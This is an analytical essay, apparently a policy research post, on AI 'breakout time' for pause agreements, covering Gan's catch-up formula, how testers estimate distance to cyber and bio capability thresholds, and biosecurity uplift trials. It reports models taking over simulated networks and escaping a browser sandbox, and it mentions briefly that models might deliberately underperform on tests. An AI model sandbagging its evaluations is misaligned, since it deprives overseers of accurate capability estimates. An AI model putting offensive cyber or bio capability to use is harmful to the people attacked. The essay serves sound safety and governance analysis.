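A biological attack is different because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill after the model exists. AI breakout time could therefore make a novice's attack look much closer than it is, just as Iran's breakout time in 2022 made a nuclear weapon look much closer than it was. AI breakout time would be less misleading for an attack by a trained virologist with a laboratory.

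There is still a case for measuring breakout time only until the model is built. If the weights spread, one team's breakout could help many attackers, and a small laboratory is easier to hide than a large data centre. But governments can also act on the steps between the model and an attack. For example, Barnett and Scher think monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at small cost. If such monitoring reliably delayed attackers by a year, negotiators could accept a shorter breakout time for building the model and might not have to destroy as many existing models.

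## How can the time needed to close a capability gap be computed?

Estimates of AI breakout time rest largely on judgement, because AI has no equivalent of the formula for centrifuges. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has derived a formula for something narrower, the time a follower would need to catch up if the leading country in AI stopped advancing and the follower continued. A country considering a pause would want to know this catch-up time, since it is roughly how long its rival could cheat before the lead was gone.

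Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI systems can automate the engineering side of machine learning, and at 1 they surpass human scientists in every field. The leader begins at 0 and the follower slightly below it. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to reach 1.

### Gap, lag, catch-up time and response window

The capability gap is the difference between the two countries' scores. The calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current score. The lag is easier to observe because release dates are public. For example, Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026.

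The response window is shorter than the catch-up time if the leader needs time to restart its research. If catching up takes twelve months and restarting takes two, someone has to discover the cheating within ten months.

The lag depends on how fast the leader progressed before it stopped, while the catch-up time depends on how fast the follower can progress afterwards.

### The formula

The follower in Gan's model has two sources of progress. One is its own research. The other is diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader, for instance when it trains its models on the outputs of the leader's models or adopts algorithms the leader discovered. In the simplest version, own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a, while diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of whatever gap remains. Once the leader halts, a gap of size G shrinks each month by about

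a + δG

If the gap is G₀ at the moment of the halt, then t months later it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts.

The lag depends on the same quantities. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both countries were advancing by a + δG₀ a month, so the lag was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves only u:

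T* ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If a follower learns almost nothing from the leader, u is close to 0 and the ratio is close to 1, so the lag is a good estimate of the catch-up time. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on the leader.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up, a ratio of 2, so u must be about 3.9 (4.9 × ln(4.9) ÷ 3.9 is almost exactly 2). Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's initial progress, and δ is about 13% a month. The table shows the gap from the halt onwards, with every figure as a share of the original gap.

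| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 13.3% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 59% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 31% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 9 | 12% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. As long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, the follower never passes it, because diffusion falls to zero as the gap closes. In Gan's calibration, the leader could do this with less than 1% of its computing power. But the gap would shrink almost to nothing, leaving the leader hardly any time to respond to a surprise.

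### Where the twelve months come from

Gan took the twelve-month figure from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation, rather than predicting it with the formula. The group puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both estimates are the group's judgements, and the post shows no calculation behind them.

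Gan takes both figures as given and solves the formula for the share of the follower's progress that must come from diffusion. The share is 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. Gan has no direct measurement of the share to check these results against.

The fit also implies that the follower is very weak on its own. In the fuller version of the model, the follower's own research amounts to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. That seems low for a serious rival, and a follower with stronger research and the same lag would catch up sooner.

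The formula shows what a leader might gain by protecting its secrets. In the fuller model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. But knowledge may not leak at a steady rate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI companies can't currently prevent a state from stealing their models. A successful theft could close the whole gap at once, if the thief had the chips and skill to use the model.

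### How growing compute shortens the time

The calculation so far holds the speed of the follower's own research constant. In the fuller model, each country's stock of chips doubles every six months, even during a pause. Gan assumes that four times as many chips only double the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year.

Suppose both countries comply for a year and the follower then starts to cheat. The gap and the initial contribution from diffusion are the same as on the first day, but the follower's own research runs twice as fast, so its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61. After two years of compliance, it falls to 5.74 months. The simple formula gives similar results, about 8.2 months if *a* doubles and about 5.1 if it quadruples.

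Inspectors who need ten months to discover cheating would therefore catch it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

### How short is too short?

Gan adds a game to find out when the window becomes too short. Each country decides whether to accept an agreement and pay for monitoring, and then whether to cheat. The payoffs, in invented units, are 2.5 each if both countries comply and 1.0 each if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if there is no timely response, but if inspectors catch it within the window, the other country restarts and both get 1.0.

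Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32% chance of catching it in time, because its expected payoff, 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, is then about 2.5, the same as the payoff from cooperating. To reach 32% in twelve months, inspectors must average 0.032 findings a month. To reach it in 5.74 months, they must average 0.067. Monitoring that intense would reduce each country's payoff by 1.8 units, and both would refuse it because cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing.

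The two sides break even at a window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the leader can restart instantly, the window equals the follower's catch-up time, which falls to 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the agreement in the example no longer holds.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat in this game, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Governments that believed a single breakout could be catastrophic would probably want that chance of success to be closer to 10%. By the same formula, cutting it to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring even on the first day, which would cost more than three times what either country gains by cooperating.

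The date of 18.9 months is also much less certain than its precision suggests. Gan says no evidence guides the values the example places on survival and strategic control. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent any agreement from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart, the last date would be month 10.9.

In the example, a race also has a lower chance of catastrophe, 40% compared with 80% in the simulations. When Gan uses the simulated risks, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting rather than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. With those risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

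The direction of the result stays the same under these changes. In every case Gan tested where the leader had any time to respond at the start, it had less after two years. That is a real problem for a plan like Plan A, whose pause would last five years.

### Rivals with more compute

A follower with more computing power has a shorter catch-up time from the beginning. Each follower in this table starts six months behind.

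| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, mostly diffusion | 12.0 months | 8.61 | 5.74 | month 18.9 |
| Half the leader's compute, no diffusion | 6.0 months | 3.26 | 1.71 | never starts |
| Same compute as the leader, no diffusion | 4.4 months | 2.37 | 1.22 | never starts |

A follower six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader because, with equal compute, it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Cheaper monitoring could still make an agreement possible, since at half the cost the critical window is only 3.45 months.

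If the two countries are equal in capability as well, the leader has no response window by this definition, because any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement can start. If a decisive lead requires twelve months of progress, the agreement holds until month 12.4, and if it requires the full 18 months, the agreement holds until month 22.8.

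### Why being overtaken counts as losing

That question also applies to unequal rivals, but the main example answers it by assuming that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it. Gan acknowledges that this loss does not follow from the physical model, the part that tracks compute and capability.

In one of the paper's simulations, the follower starts cheating on the first day of a 36-month pause, and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower passes the leader after twelve months and stays ahead for the next two years. But the leader reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, so the breakout fails if winning means getting there first. Once ahead, the follower can no longer learn from the leader, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

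So overtaking is decisive only if the follower can do something important with its temporary lead. It could use its better models to speed up AI research, which would need little extra integration. But the model already counts that benefit, since research becomes more productive as capability rises, and the follower still arrives second. The decisive advantage would therefore have to come from something else, presumably military or economic power, and the follower would have to connect its models to weapons, intelligence systems or factories and use them on a large scale. The model includes a delay for the leader's restart, but none for this integration and deployment by the follower.

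People disagree about how much a short lead would matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI. Gan's scale partly supports this near the top, where the last three months of a full-speed race cover half the distance. But the follower's six-month lag is only about 6% of the scale when the pause in the main example begins.

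Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being slightly ahead would be enough for a decisive advantage. If progress is fairly continuous, a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the first country to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only under certain conditions, including a very rapid leap in military capability and a way to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A technology that spread gradually through the economy, as in the Industrial Revolution, would not necessarily give its leading developer such an advantage.

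The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models the gap in the quality of two economies' AI separately from the gap in how widely they use it. Better technology widens the gap in use over time, though a shortage of hardware can limit this widening. Both gaps affect income, so a follower that catches up in technology can remain poorer because it has deployed less. Sytsma studies economic rather than military power and assumes that advanced AI can fully replace human labour, so the results don't apply directly to Gan's breakout.

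### Adding the missing delay

The simplest way to put integration and deployment back into Gan's calculation is to add the time the follower needs to turn parity into a usable advantage:

response window = catch-up time + time from parity to usable advantage − time to restart

Each month of delay for the follower then offsets one month of delay for the leader. Gan doesn't calculate the effect of such a delay on the agreement, but it can be worked out from the paper's figures. The catch-up time falls to 5.45 months at month 25.4 of the pause. If the follower needed another 1.44 months to use its lead, the response window at that point would still be 6.89 months. **A delay of only about six weeks would therefore extend the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.4.** With an equal-compute follower, a delay of about two and a half months would be enough for an agreement to start.

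This assumes that the leader can still recover after the follower has passed it. In the main example the leader probably could, because its research is much faster. Against a rival with equal compute, the leader might not catch up after restarting, so the extra months would be worth less.

The delay could also be negative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a state that pioneers a breakthrough can still fall behind if it fails to integrate the technology into its operations. By the same reasoning, a follower that was better at using AI might gain an advantage before its models caught up, and the response window would close earlier than Gan's formula implies.

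The delay could also shrink during a pause. An agreement that stopped countries from developing better models might still let their armed forces integrate the ones they already had. After two years of that work, a follower that secretly built a better model might only have to substitute it for the old one. The delay would then be shortest late in the pause, when the catch-up time was already short.

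## How do testers judge how close a model is to a threshold?

Gan's formulas start from a capability score between 0 and 1, but no existing test produces one. Testers have a model's results on a set of tasks and a threshold described only in words. To estimate the distance between them, they can count the tasks the model passed, or the steps it completed on one long task. They can also estimate how much help the model still needs from an expert, or how long the tasks it can do would take a person.

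### Counting tasks and steps

The simplest measure is the share of tasks a model passes. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra is clearly better, but we can't tell how close it is to being dangerous without knowing what score would count as dangerous. The 140 challenges it failed may also be much harder than the 86 it solved.

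Testers use human scores as a reference point. On questions set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), people with a PhD or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. AISI reports that models are now far ahead of the experts in biology. But it also says that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory.

Testers can measure a model's partial progress on a long task. In AISI's The Last Ones, a model has to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed an average of 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished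 it in 6 of 10.

Three complete runs raised Mythos Preview's average to 22 steps, about two-thirds of the way, which is further than it usually got. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, hardly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview apparently gained most of its lead by sometimes getting past whatever stopped its other attempts.

Small gains in reliability also compound over a long task. If a model had the same chance of completing each step and couldn't retry, it would finish a 32-step task 19% of the time at 95% per step, and 52% of the time at 98%. Real models do retry, and some steps are harder than others, but this calculation shows how a model can go from rarely finishing to finishing about half the time without seeming much better at any single step.

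Zero Energy, a later AISI test, gave even less warning. It simulates a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A setup error gave both Astra models more access at the start than AISI intended, which made the test easier than planned. But the success rate still rose from 0% to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with no intermediate score that might have warned testers.

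### Measuring the help a model still needs

Models that fail the same task may need very different amounts of help to complete it. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring that help in bits, with fewer bits meaning the model is closer to completing the task alone. At each step the model suggests several actions, and a human expert picks the best. Picking one of eight options supplies three bits of information, because 2³ = 8, so a task that takes five such choices needs 15 bits of help.

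The bits also give a rough estimate of the model's chance of success without help. If only one option in eight is good enough at each of the five steps, a model choosing at random among its own suggestions would succeed, on average, once in 32,768 (8⁵) attempts.

But often several of the options would work, and then the model is much closer to success than this calculation implies. Højmark and colleagues tested the method later that year and found that it underestimated the true success rate on all their tasks, which in a safety test is worse than overestimating it.

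### Measuring the length of tasks

A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Length means the time a human expert would take, though the model may be much faster. Testers give the model tasks of many lengths, measure how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which it succeeds, say, 50% or 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

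Time horizons let testers plot many models on one scale and see how fast the frontier is moving. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't yet say whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

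However, the scale has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models well. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process on each. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Most of the task lengths are also estimates, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks.

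### Extrapolating to a catastrophe

If someone can say how long a horizon a catastrophe requires, the rest is easy to calculate:

time left = log₂(horizon needed ÷ present horizon) × doubling time

The forum post *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* leaves out human misuse of AI and assumes that an AI system acting on its own would need a horizon of at least 2,000 hours, or one working year, to kill 100 million people. When the post was written in 2025, the best models had a horizon of about two hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take about ten doublings, or five years at one doubling every six months.

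METR has since estimated that Mythos Preview's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, is 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. Several later estimates are close to four months. The table shows how long it would take to reach 2,000 hours at each rate, and adds two shorter end points, a working week and a working month.

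| Horizon needed | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a week) | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 167 hours (a month) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |

Counting from April 2026, the last row gives dates between December 2027 and the start of 2030. **These dates are not forecasts of a catastrophe, because both the starting point and the end point of the calculation are uncertain.** METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point is only a lower bound. If the true figure for Mythos Preview were 32 hours, every time in the table would be shorter by one doubling time.

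The 2,000-hour end point, about one year of work, is a guess. The post uses it as a lower bound and suggests that causing a catastrophe would take decades or even centuries of skilled labour. If the right figure were 20 years, that would add 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at four months per doubling.

A reply to the post argues for measuring the longest piece of work that can't be split, rather than the total amount of labour. An AI system can already write a billion words of fiction, which would take a person far longer than a year, because it can do the work in small pieces. The commenter isn't sure that causing a catastrophe involves any unsplittable piece as long as a year. They think that once models can reliably do month-long tasks, task length may not limit them any more than it limits people. They think this could even be true once models can do week-long tasks, but consider it unlikely.

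I find this objection persuasive as far as it goes, but it doesn't supply a better end point.

### Why tests lag behind capability

A test shows only what a model managed on that occasion, so the result is a minimum estimate of the model's capability. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) work out how far below its true capability this estimate is likely to be.

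In their model, every AI system has a true level of danger on a scale from 0 to 10, and testers report the highest level at which a test detects danger. How good the tests are at each level is given by a detection rate, r. If a system's true level is y, the chance that testers report a level no higher than x is

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

With a constant rate k, this equals e^(−k(y − x)), and the report falls short of the true level by about 1/k on average.

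If the threshold is at level 5 and the rate is 0.5, the chance that testers haven't noticed the crossing by the time systems reach level 10 is e^(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. If testers run out of hard tests and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to e^(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or 41%. The table compares weak tests, with a rate of 0.5, to tests four times as sensitive, with a rate of 2. These rates are the ones that reproduce the paper's results. The lag is how many levels of danger past the threshold systems have moved when testers notice.

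| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag if testers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (rate 2) throughout | almost 0% | 0.5 levels |
| Weak (rate 0.5) throughout | 8% | 1.5 levels |
| Strong up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 levels |
| Weak up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 levels |

When the hard tests disappear, the number of crossings that testers never notice rises fivefold. The average lag for weak tests falls from 1.5 levels to 1.27 only because it leaves out those crossings.

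Testers could instead concentrate on the most dangerous levels. If the good tests all start above level 6, testers are likely to eventually notice that a system has crossed the threshold, but about one level later than if the good tests had come first. Until then, they would have little idea how quickly systems were approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests of the most dangerous levels and tests close to the current frontier.

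The model's numbers are invented, and it assumes that one scale can capture danger and that tests never raise a false alarm. Its main lesson is still relevant to real tests. AISI's hacking tasks stop at 12 hours, the level the best AI models have now reached, and Bova and colleagues expect sensitivity to fall further if AI models have incentives to do badly on purpose.

### How large should a safety margin be?

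Because tests lag and safeguards take time to build, a developer that waits for a positive result at the threshold may act too late. The usual solution is an early-warning level, a lower score at which the developer starts to prepare. The faster models improve, the lower that score needs to be.

Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 2,000 hours, and the developer tests every six months and needs another six to prepare its safeguards. A model just below the warning level at one test could then improve for twelve months before the safeguards are ready. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is three doublings, so the warning level should be no higher than 250 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days it should be about 117 hours, and with 196 days about 550. If the tests also underestimate the horizon by one and a half doublings, the 250-hour warning level should be lowered to about 90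 hours.

The margin therefore has to grow when progress speeds up. A developer that set its warning level when the doubling time seemed to be eight months would have allowed for growth by a factor of 2.8 over the year. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would have needed to allow for a factor of 5.9.

To provide this warning, Karnofsky suggests designing cheaper tests that any model able to pass one of his "limit evals" should also pass. When a model passes a cheaper test, the developer knows to prepare the limit eval. This works only while developers can still find tests that models fail.

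Judging how close a model is to a threshold has become harder. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes AI research tasks that METR designed to take experts eight hours. Such tasks can take months to design, but models already performed about as well as the experts had after two hours. Painter, METR's policy director, expected that models might soon match what experts achieve in the full eight.

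OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, show how short the warning can be. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and by early August it thought Astra might be Critical. High has its own purpose and isn't a formal early-warning level for Critical, but anyone who used it that way had about six months' warning.

### What the thresholds count

Testers who agree on what a model can do could still disagree about how close it is to danger, because thresholds are defined differently. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could introduce new ones. Models at either threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

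OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human intervention. The second is that the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

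Both conditions are about a model working alone. A model that made a skilled criminal group ten times faster, but still needed the group, would meet neither. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* warns that even the lower High level has this problem, because AI could greatly help human hackers before it automates their work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI didn't measure such help in the Zero Energy test either. By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes lowering barriers for malicious actors in its definition of cyber risk.

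In biology and chemistry, thresholds more often describe a person using a model. The policies Karnofsky quoted in December 2024 each described a different kind of person, and his own proposals added a state programme.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | What counts as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | anyone with basic training in a relevant field | meaningfully better help with creating a threat |
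| OpenAI, 2024 (alternative) | an expert | developing a new kind of threat |
| Google, 2024 | a non-expert | significant help with known biological threats, compared with other means |
| Anthropic, 2024 | probably non-state attackers first | a substantial rise in the risk of catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks |
| Karnofsky's proposal, 2024 | a moderately resourced state programme | far more damaging weapons |

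A model could pass the threshold for experts while falling well short of the one for novices, so there is no single distance to the biological threshold. Google and Anthropic also measured uplift, which is how much a model helps compared with the alternatives, so the distance also depends on what those alternatives are.

Safeguards are another source of confusion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its policy, gave one risk level before safeguards and another after them. OpenAI now judges capabilities and safeguards separately. It rated Astra Critical for its capabilities, then decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. Bova and colleagues warn that a developer that reports only the risk after safeguards may make a dangerous model look safe, even though the safeguards are new and not well understood.

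OpenAI describes Astra as able to do these things "with the right tools and access". OpenAI's Critical rating assumes that an attacker already has both, so it doesn't measure how long they would take to get.

### What "cannot rule out" does to a distance

OpenAI reached its finding on Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it said that Astra did meet the threshold.

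OpenAI attributed the final step to more evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, and Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

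This is strong evidence of what Astra can do to one browser and one operating system. The threshold requires "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra met it. The Zero Energy result three months later is closer to the second condition, because AISI gave Astra only an objective. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions against treating that result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

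Whether a developer "cannot rule out" that its model has crossed a threshold depends on the tests as much as on the model. Suppose the evidence puts one model between zero and twelve months from a threshold and another between zero and one month. Both developers would say they cannot rule out a crossing, though the second model is probably much closer. Better tests might then narrow the first range to between eight and ten months, which would make that model seem further from the threshold even though it hadn't changed.

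The model by Bova and colleagues can be used to estimate how likely it is that a system has crossed a threshold when tests find nothing. Suppose that, before testing, a system is equally likely to be below the threshold or one level past it. Weak tests, with a rate of 0.5, would miss a system past the threshold 61% of the time. If they find nothing, there is still a 38% chance that the system has crossed it. Strong tests, with a rate of 2, reduce that chance to 12%. Whether 12% is low enough to "rule out" the capability is a policy choice, and OpenAI did not say what probability it would accept.

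Developers have good reason to act on such a weak statement. A developer that needs proof of danger before it responds can avoid responding by not looking very hard. Requiring it to rule danger out gives it a reason to test well, because poor tests would leave its work under restrictions. OpenAI accepted such restrictions with its August announcement, when it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical.

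Once a model reaches the top level, the rating can't distinguish it from a more capable one. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it designed to find security flaws and write attacks that exploit them. This model is also rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Both models are at a distance of zero on OpenAI's scale, just as Iran's breakout time was zero while its uranium stock kept growing.

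## What stands between a capable model and actual harm?

Not all real attackers have the tools and access that OpenAI's Critical rating assumes. CSIS uses the metaphor of ladders and gates to describe how they differ. A gate is the point at which a particular harm, such as releasing a lethal pathogen, becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach the gate, including expertise, money, equipment, materials and staff. Most actors have some of these before they use AI, and a model supplies some of what they lack.

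The height of a gate shows how hard the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be. And the same model leaves different actors at different distances from the same gate. For a biological weapon, the picture looks roughly like this:

| Actor | Already has | What a model could add | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | time and an internet connection | explanations, a written plan, advice when something fails | materials, a laboratory, practical skill |
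| Trained biologist with a laboratory | skill and equipment | knowledge from outside their speciality, speed | some materials, colleagues, a way to spread the pathogen |
| State programme | staff, money, laboratories, materials | new designs, speed | possibly very little |

The amount a model improves an actor's capabilities can be a misleading measure of danger. A model might help a novice far more than a state programme and still leave the novice far from able to cause harm, while the small amount of help it gives the state programme is exactly what that programme lacked. CSIS therefore wants testers to name the harm, the actor and the bottleneck that the model weakens, and then list the human help still needed and the physical obstacles that remain.

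Most public studies have tested novices. According to the press article *Bio hazards*, researchers still lack good data on whether AI gives more help to people with experience in biology. This gap matters because novices may not be the users to worry about most. Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis reports that in 2026 Anthropic's models received requests about pathogens that apparently came from state laboratories abroad.

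### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Even for novices, the large gain in writing protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) seems to conflict with the lack of a clear gain in the laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It checked the scale by having people carry out selected protocols in a laboratory.

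AISI doesn't say how many people in each group succeeded, so the 4.7-fold increase in the odds of success can't be converted into an increase in the success rate. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, which had 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,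 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody showed either group how to use the equipment or told them which materials to pick.

The main outcome was the share of people who completed the three core tasks, which was 5.2% with AI (4 of 77) and 6.6% without it (5 of 76).

A difference of one person is too small to show which group had the advantage, but the result limits how large AI's benefit is likely to have been. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as it did for writing protocols, about 19 people in the AI group should have finished instead of 4. At the low end of AISI's interval, the number would have been about 13, which the trial's margin of error doesn't quite exclude.

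On less demanding measures, the AI group did somewhat better, with a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In the task that involved growing human cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though that difference could be chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or reduced the chance of success, but they put the probability that it helped at about 85%.

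The trial was less sensitive than its designers intended. They had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. So it is decent evidence against a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

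### Why both results can hold

AI can greatly improve people's ability to write a feasible protocol yet have an effect in the laboratory that is hard to detect, because a person needs more than a protocol to succeed. Suppose that 20% of novices can write a feasible protocol without AI and 54% can with it, and that one in ten of those who have one can carry it out. Then 2% finish without AI and 5.4% with it. In groups of 77, that is about two people compared with four, a difference too small to detect in a trial of that size.

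In this example the gain exists but is hidden. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 suggests that the real gain was smaller than 2.7-fold. One likely reason is that nobody in the laboratory had to write a protocol from scratch. People in the internet group could look for existing instructions and watch someone follow them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

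Another reason is that the models often gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method before doing any work by hand. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 33 people used the correct pieces, 29 also used a method that could work, and 12 succeeded.

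This changes what we can infer from the trial about manual skill. If 56 people had the right materials and 12 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 21%, which makes practical skill look like a severe obstacle. If only 29 had a chance, the rate was 41%. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory.

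Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. A model can solve the problem of choosing materials without lab work, so this part of the distance may already have shrunk, though no one has run another trial to measure it.

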